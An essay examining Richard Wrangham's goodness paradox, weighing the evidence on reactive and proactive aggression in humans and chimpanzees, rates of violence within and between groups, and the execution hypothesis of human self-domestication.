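# The goodness paradox: why humans who behave well in groups can also enable large-scale harm

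## What is the goodness paradox?

The goodness paradox is that people are unusually peaceful towards those they live among, yet unusually good at organising the killing of others. Richard Wrangham, a Harvard primatologist, named the paradox in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019). He told the journalist Curtis Abraham, in *The evolution of human aggression*, that humans are both one of the least aggressive species and one of the most aggressive.

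Wrangham illustrates the peaceful half of the paradox with an aeroplane. A few hundred strangers sit with their elbows touching for hours, and hardly anybody throws a punch. In Louise Fabiani's retelling in her Undark review, the same number of adult chimpanzees would be tearing into each other. The violent half appears when the same people go to war as soldiers. They sit just as quietly on the flight, then help to kill people who have never harmed them. Organised killing is also older than armies. Wrangham points to Nataruk in Kenya, where Marta Lahr and colleagues found the remains of a massacre among hunter-gatherers that took place some 10,000 years ago.

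Social scientists call the people someone sees as members of their own group the in-group, and everyone else the out-group. A person belongs to a family, a town and a country at once, and which of these counts as "us" depends on the occasion. The in-group can also include strangers. *Honor in the Wild*, a paper on violence and social order, describes humans as helpful towards people they have never met, provided they recognise them as members of their own cultural group. The rules of conduct differ between the in-group and the out-group. The writer Rob Henderson, in *The Distinctiveness of Human Aggression*, quotes a description of societies in which a man earns merit by killing and plundering outsiders, while the same acts within his own society would bring discord and weakness.

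### Hobbes, Rousseau and the single scale

The paradox bears on an old debate about whether humans are peaceful by nature. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a government would prey on one another. A century later, Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that humans were naturally peaceful and that society corrupted them. After Darwin, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley sided with Hobbes, and the Russian naturalist and anarchist Peter Kropotkin sided with Rousseau.

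In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2018), Wrangham argues that both camps in the debate are partly right but share a mistake. Rousseau and Kropotkin were right that people seldom lash out at one another, and Hobbes and Huxley were right that people readily carry out planned killings. Both camps wrongly treated aggression as a single quantity that is either high or low in human nature, with society accounting for the rest of our behavior. In *How violence pointed to virtue*, Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette that anthropologists kept using this single scale decades after biologists and psychologists had divided aggression into two types.

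This resolves the disagreement between Hobbes and Rousseau only if the two kinds of aggression are distinct, and not one kind described in two ways.

### Reactive and proactive aggression

Reactive aggression is an immediate, emotional attack in response to a threat or provocation. Proactive aggression is a planned attack made to achieve a goal, often without strong emotion. *Why are humans so kind, yet so cruel?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, illustrates the difference with a cat. The cat may claw you when you pat its belly, which is reactive, or creep up and pounce on your foot, which is proactive.

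The two types of aggression also serve different purposes. Wrangham told Abraham that reactive aggression is mostly defensive and stops a rival from taking food or challenging for rank. An animal uses proactive aggression to achieve a goal, such as taking a resource that another individual is guarding or killing an infant.

Planning lets attackers wait until the odds favor them. Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette that in more than 60 recorded killings of chimpanzees, the attackers came away unhurt, although the victims were immensely strong and fighting for their lives. Five against one is enough, since four can each hold a limb while the fifth injures the victim. This kind of planned group attack, usually against an outnumbered victim, is called coalitionary proactive aggression. Wrangham draws the hopeful conclusion that evenly matched sides should not attack each other, because neither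 can do so safely. This holds only to the extent that people judge the odds correctly and those who order an attack bear its risks.

Chimpanzees show both types of aggression and direct them at different targets. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, describes how males raiding a neighbouring territory sniff the ground, stop to listen, and stalk a victim in silence before a sudden assault. Gang attacks within a community involve no stalking and tend to erupt from a contest for rank. In three of the 13 cases he examined, the aggressors were also hurt.

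### The wiring

Most of what biologists know about the brain circuits behind aggression comes from cats, rats and mice. Walter Hess began the work by showing that applying an electric current to particular points in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, makes an animal bite almost at once. Later experimenters mapped which points produce which kind of attack. According to *The Role of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Violent Intraspecific Aggression*, researchers now agree that the outer part of the hypothalamus controls a cat's or rat's attacks on prey, while an area nearer the midline and the base controls fights with its own species.

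*Aggression, Aggression-Related Psychopathologies and Their Models* traces the brain circuit for each type of aggression. The circuit for fights between rivals runs from the medial prefrontal cortex through the medial amygdala and the mediobasal hypothalamus to the dorsal part of the periaqueductal grey, a column of cells in the midbrain. The circuit for predatory attack runs from the orbitofrontal cortex through the central amygdala and the lateral hypothalamus to the ventral part of the same column. The circuits pass through different parts of the same large structures, which is what Wrangham means when he says that the two types share brain regions but have separate pathways. He adds that in cats, some connections between the pathways allow one type of attack to suppress the other while it is under way.

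Wrangham applies these findings to planned violence against one's own species, but a cat that kills a rat is hunting, so the hunting circuit is at best a stand-in for that kind of violence. The closest evidence comes from experiments on rats with abnormally low levels of glucocorticoids, which are stress hormones. These rats are physiologically calm when they attack other rats, and their circuits for hunting and for fighting rivals are active at the same time, which experimenters do not see in ordinary fighting or hunting. Cold violence towards another rat therefore does draw on the hunting circuit, as we would expect from Wrangham's account, but it also draws on the circuit for fighting rivals.

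The evidence in people is less direct. *Cold-Blooded and on Purpose* (Belfry and Kolla, 2021) reviewed 74 studies of the biology of human proactive aggression. The most consistent finding was that proactive aggression goes with a slow resting heart rate. One explanation is that people with low physical arousal seek risk to raise it. Another is that they feel little fear and so learn little from punishment. Reactive aggression, by contrast, goes with high arousal at the moment of attack. But one study of Chinese schoolchildren found slow resting heart rates in children who scored high on either type. Cortisol, the main human stress hormone, showed no consistent relation to proactive aggression.

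### Genes, and what breeding can change

Researchers estimate heritability, the share of variation among people that is associated with genetic differences, by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary. Belfry and Kolla found six such studies of proactive aggression, all drawn from two groups of twins, one in Quebec and one in southern California. The estimates range from 0 to 64 per cent, partly because they depend on who reports the behaviour. Among the Californian nine- and ten-year-olds, boys' self-reports gave an estimate of 50 per cent, girls' self-reports gave 0, and teachers' reports gave 45.

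How far the same genes influence both types matters more for the paradox. *Heterogeneity in the development of proactive and reactive aggression in childhood* followed 555 pairs of twins, whose teachers rated them five times between the ages of 6 and 12. A common set of genetic factors accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in children's starting levels of both types. Another set accounted for a further 17 per cent of the variation in reactive aggression alone. A third set, unrelated to the others, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in how proactive aggression changed over the years, against 13 per cent for reactive aggression.

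These figures give Wrangham's argument mixed support. Some of the genetic influence is specific to one type of aggression, so evolution could change one type more than the other. But the two types share so much genetic influence that selection against hot tempers should also reduce planned aggression, unless something else maintains it. Twin studies also can't explain a difference between humans and chimpanzees, because heritability describes variation within one population.

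Breeding experiments test this more directly. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, draws on Soviet experiments in which Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues bred silver foxes and mink for docility alone. The resulting animals were tame and also looked like domesticated ones. *A Comparison of Brain Gene Expression Levels in Domesticated and Wild Animals* describes a line of rats that breeders selected for more than 60 generations for an absence of aggression towards people. These rats tolerate handling, while rats from a parallel line bred for aggression attack any hand that reaches for them.

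So selection can lower reactive aggression fairly quickly, but it is less certain that it can do so without changing proactive aggression. Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette that breeders can produce rats with high proactive and low reactive aggression. The fox and rat lines above don't establish this, because their breeders scored how animals reacted to a person, which tests only reactive aggression. In his paper on the hypotheses, Wrangham grants that nobody knows whether or how docility is related to proactive aggression.

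In Wrangham's view, chimpanzees are high in both reactive and proactive aggression, while humans are low in reactive aggression and high in proactive aggression. Bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relatives, are less reactive than chimpanzees but far more reactive than humans, and may have little or no proactive aggression. The bonobo pattern would fit two traits that decline together, but the human pattern needs explaining because it is the only one that requires them to have changed independently.

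### Attacks that are both at once

Psychologists also disagree about the distinction. Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson argued in 2001 that for humans the field should "pull the plug" on an older version of it, which separated hostile aggression, done in anger to hurt someone, from instrumental aggression, done for some further end. They objected that this version confuses a person's motive with how much thought goes into the attack, by treating angry attacks as always automatic and instrumental ones as always planned. They also objected that it doesn't account for attacks with several motives. For example, a man humiliated by a stranger in a bar might go home, fetch a gun and wait outside until closing time. He has been provoked and is furious, but he also has a plan. Anderson and Bushman (2002), in *Human Aggression*, instead offered a single framework, the general aggression model, in which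 circumstances and personality affect behaviour through a person's thoughts, feelings and level of arousal.

Some acts of war are harder to classify than bar fights. As quoted in *Honor in the Wild*, Wrangham's book defines proactive aggression as an attack for a reward "rather than an effort to remove the source of fear or threat". A pre-emptive strike is an effort to remove a threat, so it falls outside this definition. But frightened people may spend months planning one, and such planning is characteristic of proactive aggression.

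Even in chimpanzees, reactive and proactive aggression can be hard to tell apart. Wrangham recounts the death of Pimu, an alpha male at Mahale in Tanzania. Pimu bit a rival during a grooming session, the rival bit back, and the two fought. Nine minutes after the fight began, the rival had gone, but four other males arrived and attacked the wounded Pimu on and off for more than two hours. He died, and the male who led the attack became alpha. Wrangham sees little proactivity here because nothing suggests that anyone had planned the killing. Yet he also says that the leader had apparently heard the fighting and come to take advantage of it, which sounds much like an attack made for a goal.

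Defenders of the distinction respond by no longer sorting attacks into two exclusive types. *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment* treats the types as separate dimensions, so one person can be high on both, and cites research linking each to its own developmental precursors and genetic factors. *Maladaptive Aggression*, a review of impulsive aggression in the young, also calls them distinct but partly overlapping. This concession means that nobody can call a given murder or battle simply proactive, and Wrangham's remark that proactive killing is typically more common in war becomes a matter of degree.

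Based on the evidence above, I think his main argument still holds despite this criticism, because the argument is about tendencies in a species rather than how single acts are labeled. It requires only that the readiness to lash out and the readiness to plan an attack can rise and fall separately.

### Two questions under one name

The goodness paradox involves two questions that are easily confused. The first is how humans evolved to have so little reactive aggression and so much proactive aggression. Wrangham's answer is that groups of men killed the bullies among them over thousands of generations. The second is how someone who is kind to the neighbours comes to help in a massacre. Wrangham considers both questions. His book opens with notorious examples of good and bad conduct, some of them in the same person, according to a review in The Humanist, *The Goodness Paradox*.

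The philosopher Ronald Planer, in his review of *The Goodness Paradox*, thinks that the two types of aggression neatly explain how humans can have both tendencies at once. The distinction shows that the tendencies are compatible, but it doesn't explain when a decent person will act on the worse one. The trait that psychologists measure as proactive aggression is a poor guide here. Belfry and Kolla report that it is associated with bullying and callousness in children, and that researchers often find it among adult criminal offenders. The puzzle is why people who otherwise behave well take part in mass harm. Many participants never attack anyone, but do supporting work such as keeping lists or driving trains.

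The question about individuals does not depend on the answer to the question about the past. Even if no prehistoric band ever executed a bully, psychologists could still use experiments, interviews and court records to study the people who carried out the massacres of the twentieth century. And a proven evolutionary history would not explain why one guard obeyed an order and another asked for a transfer.

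Artificial intelligence raises a version of the question about individuals. A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It first learns to predict a large body of mostly human text, a stage called pretraining. Its developers then train it towards the behaviour they want, a stage called post-training. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages. These systems have no evolutionary history of raiding neighbours, but they could still pick up both sides of human behaviour from their training text, which records how people treat their friends and how they plan, justify and carry out the killing of their enemies.

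## Are humans really gentler at home and deadlier in war than other apes?

The goodness paradox rests on two factual claims: people fight within their own groups far less than other apes do, and they kill outsiders more. The evidence for the first claim is limited, but the difference is so large that it would remain even if the counts were seriously wrong. The second claim is less well supported. Neighbouring groups kill a similar share of hunter-gatherers and chimpanzees each year, and humans differ mainly in how many people they can bring into a single conflict.

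Wrangham told The Christian Science Monitor that humans are "very extreme" in the frequency of killing and of aggression between groups, and also extreme outliers in their docility within groups. Konner, an anthropologist who spent two years with the !Kung hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, asks in *A Bold New Theory Proposes That Humans Tamed Themselves* (2019) why human violence against enemy groups has been so destructive. His question is about destructiveness rather than frequency, and a species can be very destructive without killing often, so the two wordings need different evidence.

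### Fights within the group

Wrangham estimates that fights within groups are roughly 100 to 1,000 times rarer in humans than in wild chimpanzees and bonobos. Henderson, reviewing Wrangham's book, gives a narrower range, with chimpanzees 150 to 550 times more likely than human hunter-gatherers to attack a member of their own group.

These figures come from a small comparison of nonlethal physical attacks in two chimpanzee populations and one population of recently settled hunter-gatherers. Wrangham and his colleagues called the results preliminary. They did not include bonobos, though later counts suggest that bonobos would not have narrowed the gap. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that wild male bonobos directed about three times as many aggressive acts at other males as male chimpanzees did. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth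 and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on 22 groups in zoos.

A single human community is weak evidence about the whole species because it can't show how much communities differ. Detailed records of everyday fights are rare, but Burbank (1992), in *Sex, gender, and difference*, used one such collection to compare men's and women's aggression in an Australian Aboriginal community. According to a reviewer of Burbank's (1994) book based on this research, the women fought nearly as much as the men, and there were no battered women. In a community where husbands regularly beat their wives, the count of fights would be different.

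Domestic violence is also the kind of violence that outside observers are most likely to miss, because an anthropologist does not see what happens inside every home at night, whereas a primatologist can follow a chimpanzee all day. If observers missed nine of every ten attacks among the humans, the true gap would be 15 to 55 times rather than 150 to 550 times. To close the gap even at the low end, they would have had to miss 149 of every 150 attacks. Hidden domestic violence could make the published figure much too high, but it is unlikely to reverse the result.

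Chimpanzees also commit this kind of violence. Henderson quotes Wrangham's book as saying that every wild adult female chimpanzee experiences regular serious beatings from males. In one attack at Kanyawara in Uganda, a male slapped, punched and kicked a female for eight minutes, sometimes beating her with sticks. Wrangham suggests that males do this to make females give in to later demands for sex, and the male who attacks a female most often does tend to become her most frequent sexual partner.

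That explanation complicates Wrangham's use of the gap in fighting as evidence that humans have low reactive aggression. If a male chimpanzee beats a female to influence what she does weeks later, at least some chimpanzee attacks serve a goal and look more like proactive aggression. The count shows that humans attack each other less often, but it doesn't separate the two types, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from less reactive aggression.

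### Killing within the group

Although chimpanzees brawl far more often, the same research found that they and people in small-scale societies died from violence of all kinds at similar average rates. If chimpanzees make 150 times as many non-lethal attacks, then a human attack is roughly 150 times as likely to end in death. This inference is rough because the counts of deaths and brawls came from different populations. But it fits the fact that humans have weapons, and can kill with one blow an opponent whom a chimpanzee would need several allies to hold down.

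Chimpanzees kill members of their own communities, and at some sites these killings outnumber those by outsiders. In *Violent Cousins*, Wilson and Glowacki (2017) give the causes of death for two well-studied communities in Tanzania. In one at Mahale, members caused 13 of 130 deaths and neighbours caused 5. In the Kasekela community at Gombe, members caused 9 of 86 deaths and neighbours caused 8. The pattern was similar in one sample of 148 killings in forager societies, where the killers and victims belonged to the same group in more than half of the cases.

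Recent work on primates supports treating mild aggression and killing as separate traits. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, compared 100 group-living primate species, including humans, and allowed for how closely the species are related. They found that mild aggression in a species had little to do with whether its members killed each other. However, species whose members kill adults of other groups also tended to kill adults of their own.

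So humans are not unusual among primates in rarely brawling but sometimes killing. The link between killing outsiders and killing group members is harder to reconcile with the idea that humans are gentle at home and deadly in war, because it suggests that species able to kill outsiders can usually kill companions too. Majolo and colleagues lacked rates for killings, so they recorded only whether each species had at least one confirmed case. The study therefore cannot show how often either kind of killing happens.

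### Deaths between groups

Wilson and Glowacki report figures that Wrangham and others published in 2006 on deaths from attacks by other groups. Across 12 hunter-gatherer societies, the median rate was 164.5 deaths per 100,000 people a year, with rates ranging from zero to 1,000. Across five chimpanzee populations, the median was 69 using the researchers' lower estimates and 287 using their upper estimates, so the human median falls between them.

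The chimpanzee range is wide because researchers seldom see a killing. It is based on records that include 32 adult or adolescent victims. Observers watched the attack in 11 cases and found a body in 5 more. In the other 16, a chimpanzee had disappeared and researchers suspected its neighbours had killed it.

Scientific American's *Quitting the hominid fight club* criticises turning such small numbers into rates per 100,000. By its count, researchers had directly observed only 31 killings between groups since Jane Goodall began work at Gombe in 1960, and 17 of the victims were infants. The infant deaths matter to the comparison with war because a group of males seizing a baby from its mother is rather different from a raid on enemy warriors. Wilson and Glowacki summarise a larger collection of cases, drawn from more than 426 years of observation across all sites, in which 32 of the 62 victims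 of killings between communities were infants.

Other critics have argued that chimpanzees kill because people have disturbed them, for instance by clearing their forest. Researchers tested this by rating 18 chimpanzee sites and four bonobo sites for several kinds of human impact, and found that none was associated with violence, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Deadly violence a natural tendency in chimps, study finds* (2014). This is good evidence that chimpanzee killing is natural behaviour, though it doesn't make the killing rates more precise.

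### How a small group distorts a rate

To calculate a yearly death rate, researchers multiply the average size of a group by the number of years they watched it. They then divide the number of deaths by this product and multiply by 100,000.

The Kahama community at Gombe had an average of 10 members between 1973 and 1977. Ten chimpanzees over five years make 50 chimpanzee-years. In that time the neighbouring Kasekela community killed six of its adults and adolescents, counting only the cases in which observers saw the attack or found the body:

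6 ÷ 50 × 100,000 = 12,000 per 100,000 a year

One death more or less would change this result by 2,000, about twelve times the median rate for hunter-gatherers. Two more Kahama males disappeared, and counting them as victims raises the rate to 16,000.

The Kasekela community had about 46 members and has 39 years of usable records, or roughly 1,800 chimpanzee-years. Neighbours are not known for certain to have killed any of its adults or adolescents, so its rate is zero. If they killed four males who disappeared, the rate is about 220 per 100,000 a year. Pooling the two communities and counting only the certain deaths gives about 320. The same few killings therefore give a rate of 12,000, 320 or zero, depending on which communities are counted.

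The same problem arises with human groups. Wilson and Glowacki give 565 people as the median size of a hunter-gatherer ethnolinguistic group (people who share a language and identity). One death a year in such a group is a rate of 177 per 100,000, close to the median for foragers. If raiders killed five of its members in one night and nobody else in a ten-year period, an anthropologist who stayed for two years that included the raid would report a rate of 442. One who stayed for any other two years would report zero, and the rate over the full ten years would be 88.

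Medians reduce the influence of such extremes, but a median of 12 societies still depends heavily on which 12 are included. The rates for foragers and chimpanzees are similar only in that neither is clearly ten times the other.

### Which societies, and which killings

Researchers disagree over which societies to include in the comparison. Nearly all the foragers whom anthropologists have studied lived near farmers, traders or colonial governments. These neighbours may increase violence by selling guns and taking land, which leaves people with more to fight over, or reduce it by sending police. Wrangham and Glowacki (2012) therefore compared chimpanzees only with nomadic hunter-gatherers whose neighbours were also nomadic hunter-gatherers. This removes a distortion but leaves fewer societies and older records.

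In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg drew a more peaceful picture from a sample of 21 mobile forager societies. They attributed most of the 148 recorded killings to personal disputes and concluded that killing between groups was rare. Wilson and Glowacki, who have both worked with Wrangham, object that many of the societies, including the Hadza and the Mbuti, were living under a state or had been subdued by stronger neighbours, and that the Copper Inuit were so thinly spread that they rarely met anyone else. They also object that Fry and Söderberg did not report the number of people and years observed, so nobody can calculate a rate of killing from their data, and that 34 per cent of the killings were between groups even by Fry and Söderberg's own count.

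Another weakness of the sample is that one society accounted for 69 of the 148 killings, while the median society had four. Any percentage calculated across all the killings therefore largely describes that one society.

Part of the dispute is over which killings count as intergroup. If a man from one band kills a man from another, and the victim's brothers later ambush the killer, the people involved belong to different groups but their quarrel is private. Fry and Söderberg left out 13 cases, such as family feuds and the execution of outsiders, that Wilson and Glowacki would include. Including them raises the share of killings between groups from 34 to 43 per cent.

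Classifying killings by group membership is fairer for a comparison with chimpanzees, since primatologists count every killing across a community's border without knowing what provoked it. But this requires agreement on which human group to compare with a chimpanzee community. Foragers belong to a family, a band of perhaps 20 or 30 people, and an ethnolinguistic group of several hundred. A killing between two bands that speak the same language counts as war if the band is the equivalent, but as violence at home if the ethnolinguistic group is. The choice therefore changes how many deaths fall under each half of the goodness paradox, but not the total.

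### Estimates from bones and family trees

Living foragers are only a guide to the past, and direct evidence is scarce. Archaeologists look for injuries on skeletons, such as a point lodged in a bone. They can miss killings because a wound to soft tissue alone leaves no mark on the skeleton. They can also rarely tell from an injury whether the attacker came from another group. A few well-preserved massacres can make an estimate of violence too high, especially if archaeologists dig more eagerly where they have already found signs of violence.

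In 2016, José María Gómez and colleagues estimated a baseline for human lethal violence less directly, from the family tree of mammals, on the reasoning that close relatives tend to share traits. If most of a species' relatives kill their own kind, its ancestors probably did too. They then compared human societies of different periods and types with this baseline. Wilson and Glowacki report that, among societies anthropologists have described, bands had a higher median share of deaths from violence than tribes, chiefdoms or states. The share for prehistoric societies was lower but varied greatly, which could mean that early people were more peaceful or that not all killings left marks on their bones.

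Such estimates are hard to compare with Wrangham's because they cover all kinds of violence and give it as a share of all deaths instead of a yearly rate. That share can rise even if no more people are killed. If violence causes 10 of 100 deaths and disease then kills 50 fewer people, the share of deaths caused by violence doubles from 10% to 20%.

Baselines from family trees also depend on what researchers count as killing. Majolo and colleagues fault an earlier study of killing across vertebrates for combining infanticide, cannibalism and the killing of adults. A male who kills an infant to mate with its mother has a different aim from males who attack a rival community together. A species could score high on the combined measure without doing anything like war.

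These gaps allow very different histories. Mongabay's *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees* (2014) presents the view that no trace of warfare survives from before the rise of farming about 12,000 years ago. Wilson and Glowacki reply that we should expect a lack of traces from early human ancestors, because fossils are so few and the causes of their injuries so uncertain. They think it unlikely that group killing is purely a recent invention, because archaeologists have found signs of warfare among hunter-gatherers in many places. But they leave open whether humans and chimpanzees inherited it from a common ancestor or developed it separately. They also cite Bruce Knauft's proposal that killing between groups was common in that ancestor, became rare for most of human prehistory, and returned with more complex societies. The rates from recent foragers can't rule this out, because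 they cover only the latest part of that history.

### Larger armies, smaller shares

Small-scale human warfare looks much like chimpanzee raiding. In the attacks that Wilson and Glowacki describe, a party of men hides outside an enemy camp before dawn, kills the first person or two to come out, and runs. Open battles are less common and usually end after one or two people have died or been badly hurt. Chimpanzees likewise attack when the risk to themselves is low, with a median of eight attackers to each victim.

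Human and chimpanzee fighters differ most clearly in what holds them together and what they gain. A successful chimpanzee community mostly gains territory, and with it food. A human warrior may also win captives or prestige, and Wilson and Glowacki suggest that such rewards explain why men accept greater risks than chimpanzees do. Humans can also form friendships across groups, whereas chimpanzees from different communities are almost always hostile when they meet. Forager bands visit, trade and intermarry, and some gather in large numbers when food is plentiful. These ties make peace possible between neighbours, and also let people assemble a much larger force against another group.

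At the Battle of the Somme in 1916, millions of soldiers fought for months, and roughly a million of them were killed or injured. No other ape fights on anything near this scale. Yet Wilson and Glowacki also report that the likelihood of dying by violence in modern hunter-gatherer societies is high, even compared with twentieth-century states when the world wars are included.

A larger society can lose more people in war but a smaller share of its population, because armies don't grow as fast as populations. Rahul Oka and colleagues found in 2017 that larger populations field larger forces, but that these forces make up a smaller share of their people. Suppose a group of 500 people sends 50 fighters to war, a country of 50 million sends 2 million, and each loses one fighter in ten. The group loses 5 people, or 1 per cent of its population, and the country loses 200,000, or 0.4 per cent. Fighters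 on both sides faced the same risk, and the country suffered 40,000 times as many deaths, but its death rate per head is less than half as high.

A falling rate per head is therefore poor evidence that people in large states have become gentler by nature. They may be just as ready to fight, even though most of them stay at home growing food or making artillery shells. Likewise, the million casualties of the Somme don't show that British or German recruits were more violent than foragers. Governments could cause harm on that scale because they had railways, factories and conscripts, most of whom would never have attacked a stranger on their own.

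Calling modern humans "more violent" can refer to how many people their wars kill or to each person's risk of violent death. Modern states can kill more people in one war than any earlier society could, but their citizens have usually run a lower risk of violent death than foragers did. Neither fact supports the claim that humans are unusually prone to kill their neighbours, which fits Wrangham's view that humans share their high proactive aggression with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees kill members of other groups and fight constantly within their own. Humans have kept the killing but lost most of the fighting, so the main evolutionary puzzle is why they became more peaceful within their groups.

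## Did killing bullies make humans gentler?

Wrangham thinks humans became this peaceful because early groups killed their most aggressive men, generation after generation, until hot tempers became rare. He shares this idea, the execution hypothesis, with the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who developed it from studies of hunter-gatherers. Anthropologists have recorded executions among hunter-gatherers on every inhabited continent, and the victims were often bullies. The evidence that such killings changed human nature is much less direct, and recent studies of bonobos have weakened part of it.

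### From alpha male to male alliance

*The Execution Hypothesis for the Evolution of a Morality of Fairness* (Wrangham, 2021) begins half a million years ago with *Homo heidelbergensis*, which Wrangham takes to be our immediate ancestor. The species lived in groups of perhaps 20 to 30 and, as in chimpanzees and gorillas, the alpha male ranked first because he had beaten every challenger in single combat. He could be tolerant when his interests matched those of the others, but when they didn't, he took the food and mates he wanted and attacked anyone who objected. He depended on reactive aggression because he had to meet each challenge as it came.

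Between 400,000 and 300,000 years ago, language became good enough for weaker males to plot against the alpha male. They could agree on a victim, a time and a place, and kill him before he could fight back or gather allies. Wrangham calls this targeted conspiratorial killing and thinks no other vertebrate does it. Any male who tried to take the dead alpha's place risked the same death, so the position disappeared. Males with an alpha's temper left fewer offspring, and over some 12,000 generations the inherited tendency towards reactive aggression declined. Such a decline is called self-domestication when no other species has bred the animals for tameness.

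Men who could kill the strongest member of their group could also kill anyone else. In Boehm's account, people now risked death for being persistently selfish, making trouble, or even seeming to bring bad luck. Wrangham compares good behaviour under these conditions to a self-imposed tax, because people give something up to avoid a much greater loss. Natural selection would then have favoured feelings such as guilt and shame, which help a person keep a good reputation.

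Wrangham sees traces of this history of killing bullies in how people make moral choices today. People would rather let harm happen than cause it, would rather cause it as a side effect than on purpose, and would rather not touch the person they harm. All three preferences make it easier to deny blame. But Planer points out that theories in which people simply choose partners with good reputations can also explain these preferences.

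Some of the new rules, such as a ban on murder, helped most of the group, but rules that gave men authority over women or made young men obey their elders mainly helped the men who enforced them. Wrangham thinks this is why law and religion so often favour men. He also doubts that killing the alpha made women much safer. A male gorilla who rules alone is seldom harsh with his females, while males are often violent towards females in species where each female mates with several males. The hypothesis is therefore mainly about how men came to fight each other less.

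### The execution paradox

Wrangham argues that killing could make a species gentler even though the killers survive and pass on their genes. His explanation relies on the distinction between reactive and proactive aggression, which have partly separate brain circuits. The victim is typically a man who lashes out when challenged, while his killers control their tempers, wait and plan. If this happens often enough, reactive aggression falls while proactive aggression stays high, which is the unusual combination found in humans.

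The twin studies found that reactive and proactive aggression share much of their genetic influence, so something must have kept proactive aggression high while the killings reduced the reactive type. The food and mating opportunities that the plotters gained from the dead man might have done so, but nobody has measured those gains.

The hypothesis also predicts the end of only those tyrants who rule by winning fights, because they are easy targets for a plot. A leader who rules through allies is safer because the men who could plot against him support him. Wrangham says that kings and presidents are not alphas in the primate sense, because their power depends on a coalition rather than on their own fighting ability. On this view, selection against bullies did nothing to prevent people from following a calm leader who plans violence.

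### When joining a killing pays

For an individual man, joining a killing is better than living under the bully if

benefit > risk of injury × cost of injury

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the other men gains 5 units, in food and chances to mate, if the bully dies, and loses 50 if he is seriously injured himself. The table is based on the bully dying in every case, which overstates how well a man would do fighting him alone.

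| Method | Risk to each attacker | Expected cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One man challenges him openly | 40% | 20 | −15 |
| Six men attack him openly | 15% | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Six men ambush him | 1% | 0.5 | +4.5 |

The attack is worthwhile whenever each man's risk is below 10 per cent. In this example, six men in an open fight don't meet that condition, because the bully can see them coming and will probably hurt one of them. They need surprise to keep the risk low enough.

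Unlike an open fight, a plot can also be betrayed. Suppose that if someone warns the bully, he survives and attacks the plotter alone, with the same 40 per cent risk of injury as in the first row. The plot is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of betrayal exceeds about 18 per cent. Plotters therefore need to find out who is on their side before they commit themselves, and Wrangham thinks they used language to do this.

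Even in the ambush, each man has a reason to stay at home, because he gets the 5 units if the other five do the work. But staying away saves him only 0.5 units, so a little praise or blame from the others could be enough to make him join. In the open attack, staying away saves him 7.5 units, and the others would have to offer or threaten much more.

Such calculations show that the idea is coherent, but not that the conditions held. Wrangham concedes that nobody appears to have formally modelled when subordinates gain by killing an alpha in this way. He assumes that they always gain if the killing carries little risk and the alpha is selfish. That may be wrong. Sergey Gavrilets and others have shown in theory that subordinates can benefit from an alpha who contributes to collective efforts. If he does more than his share in defending the group, the others might be worse off without him, even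 if killing him carried no risk. Gavrilets has also modelled groups in which helpers come to a victim's aid against a bully, but these helpers join a fight that has already started, at great risk to themselves. A model of planned killing would need to include both the alpha's usefulness and the plotters' mistrust of one another.

### Why chimpanzee gangs don't have this effect

Chimpanzees also kill members of their own communities, so the hypothesis has to explain why they still have alphas. Boehm thought that chimpanzees, like humans, single out bullies for lethal attack. Wrangham checked this against the 13 gang attacks mentioned earlier, which Boehm had collected. The alpha was among the attackers six times and was the victim only three times. After each attack, the male who had led it was the alpha, having either kept the position or just won it. These attacks benefit the best fighter,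 so any selection they cause would favor bullying.

He attributes the difference to communication. When chimpanzees raid their neighbours, every stranger is an enemy, so they don't need to discuss whom to attack. For males to kill the alpha of their own community, each would have to know which of his companions wanted the alpha dead and would help. Chimpanzees can't tell each other this, so they wait for a fight to break out and then tend to join the winner. There are only 13 cases, three of them known just from the aftermath, so the pattern could change as observers see more attacks. Still, these cases show little if any sign that chimpanzees conspire against bullies.

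### Executions among hunter-gatherers

The best evidence that humans conspire against bullies comes from Boehm's survey of small societies without chiefs, police or prisons. When a man tries to dominate the others, they first criticise him, ridicule him or sing mocking songs about him. They may then shun him and, if he persists, kill him. Most often the group chooses one man, typically a relative of the victim, to ambush and kill him. Choosing a relative presumably lowers the risk of a feud, since the family most likely to want revenge has done the killing itself. In other cases the whole group attacks, or one man acts alone and the community approves afterwards. If the community doesn't approve, the killer risks being killed himself.

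Boehm called the resulting order a reverse dominance hierarchy because the subordinates jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. The name is slightly exaggerated, and Wrangham notes the criticism that a would-be tyrant ends up equal to the others, not below them. Boehm defended the term by arguing that the group can still kill that person.

These accounts show that small groups without governments can remove a dangerous man, often with planning, but not how common this was. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham admits that the record of capital punishment among foragers is thin, because the practice tended to disappear soon after outsiders arrived to record it. He calls for estimates of how many executions the observed changes would require.

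A rough calculation suggests that the number of executions needed could be small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each generation kills the most aggressive 1 per cent of its men before they have children, and that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in aggressiveness. This lowers the average aggressiveness of fathers by about 0.027 standard deviations. Mothers are unaffected, which halves the figure, and multiplying by 0.4 gives a fall of about 0.005 standard deviations in the children. At that rate, the average falls by one standard deviation in about 190 generations, or less than 5,000 years. The average person would then be milder than 84 per cent of the original population. For a band with eight adult men, this would take roughly one execution every 300 years.

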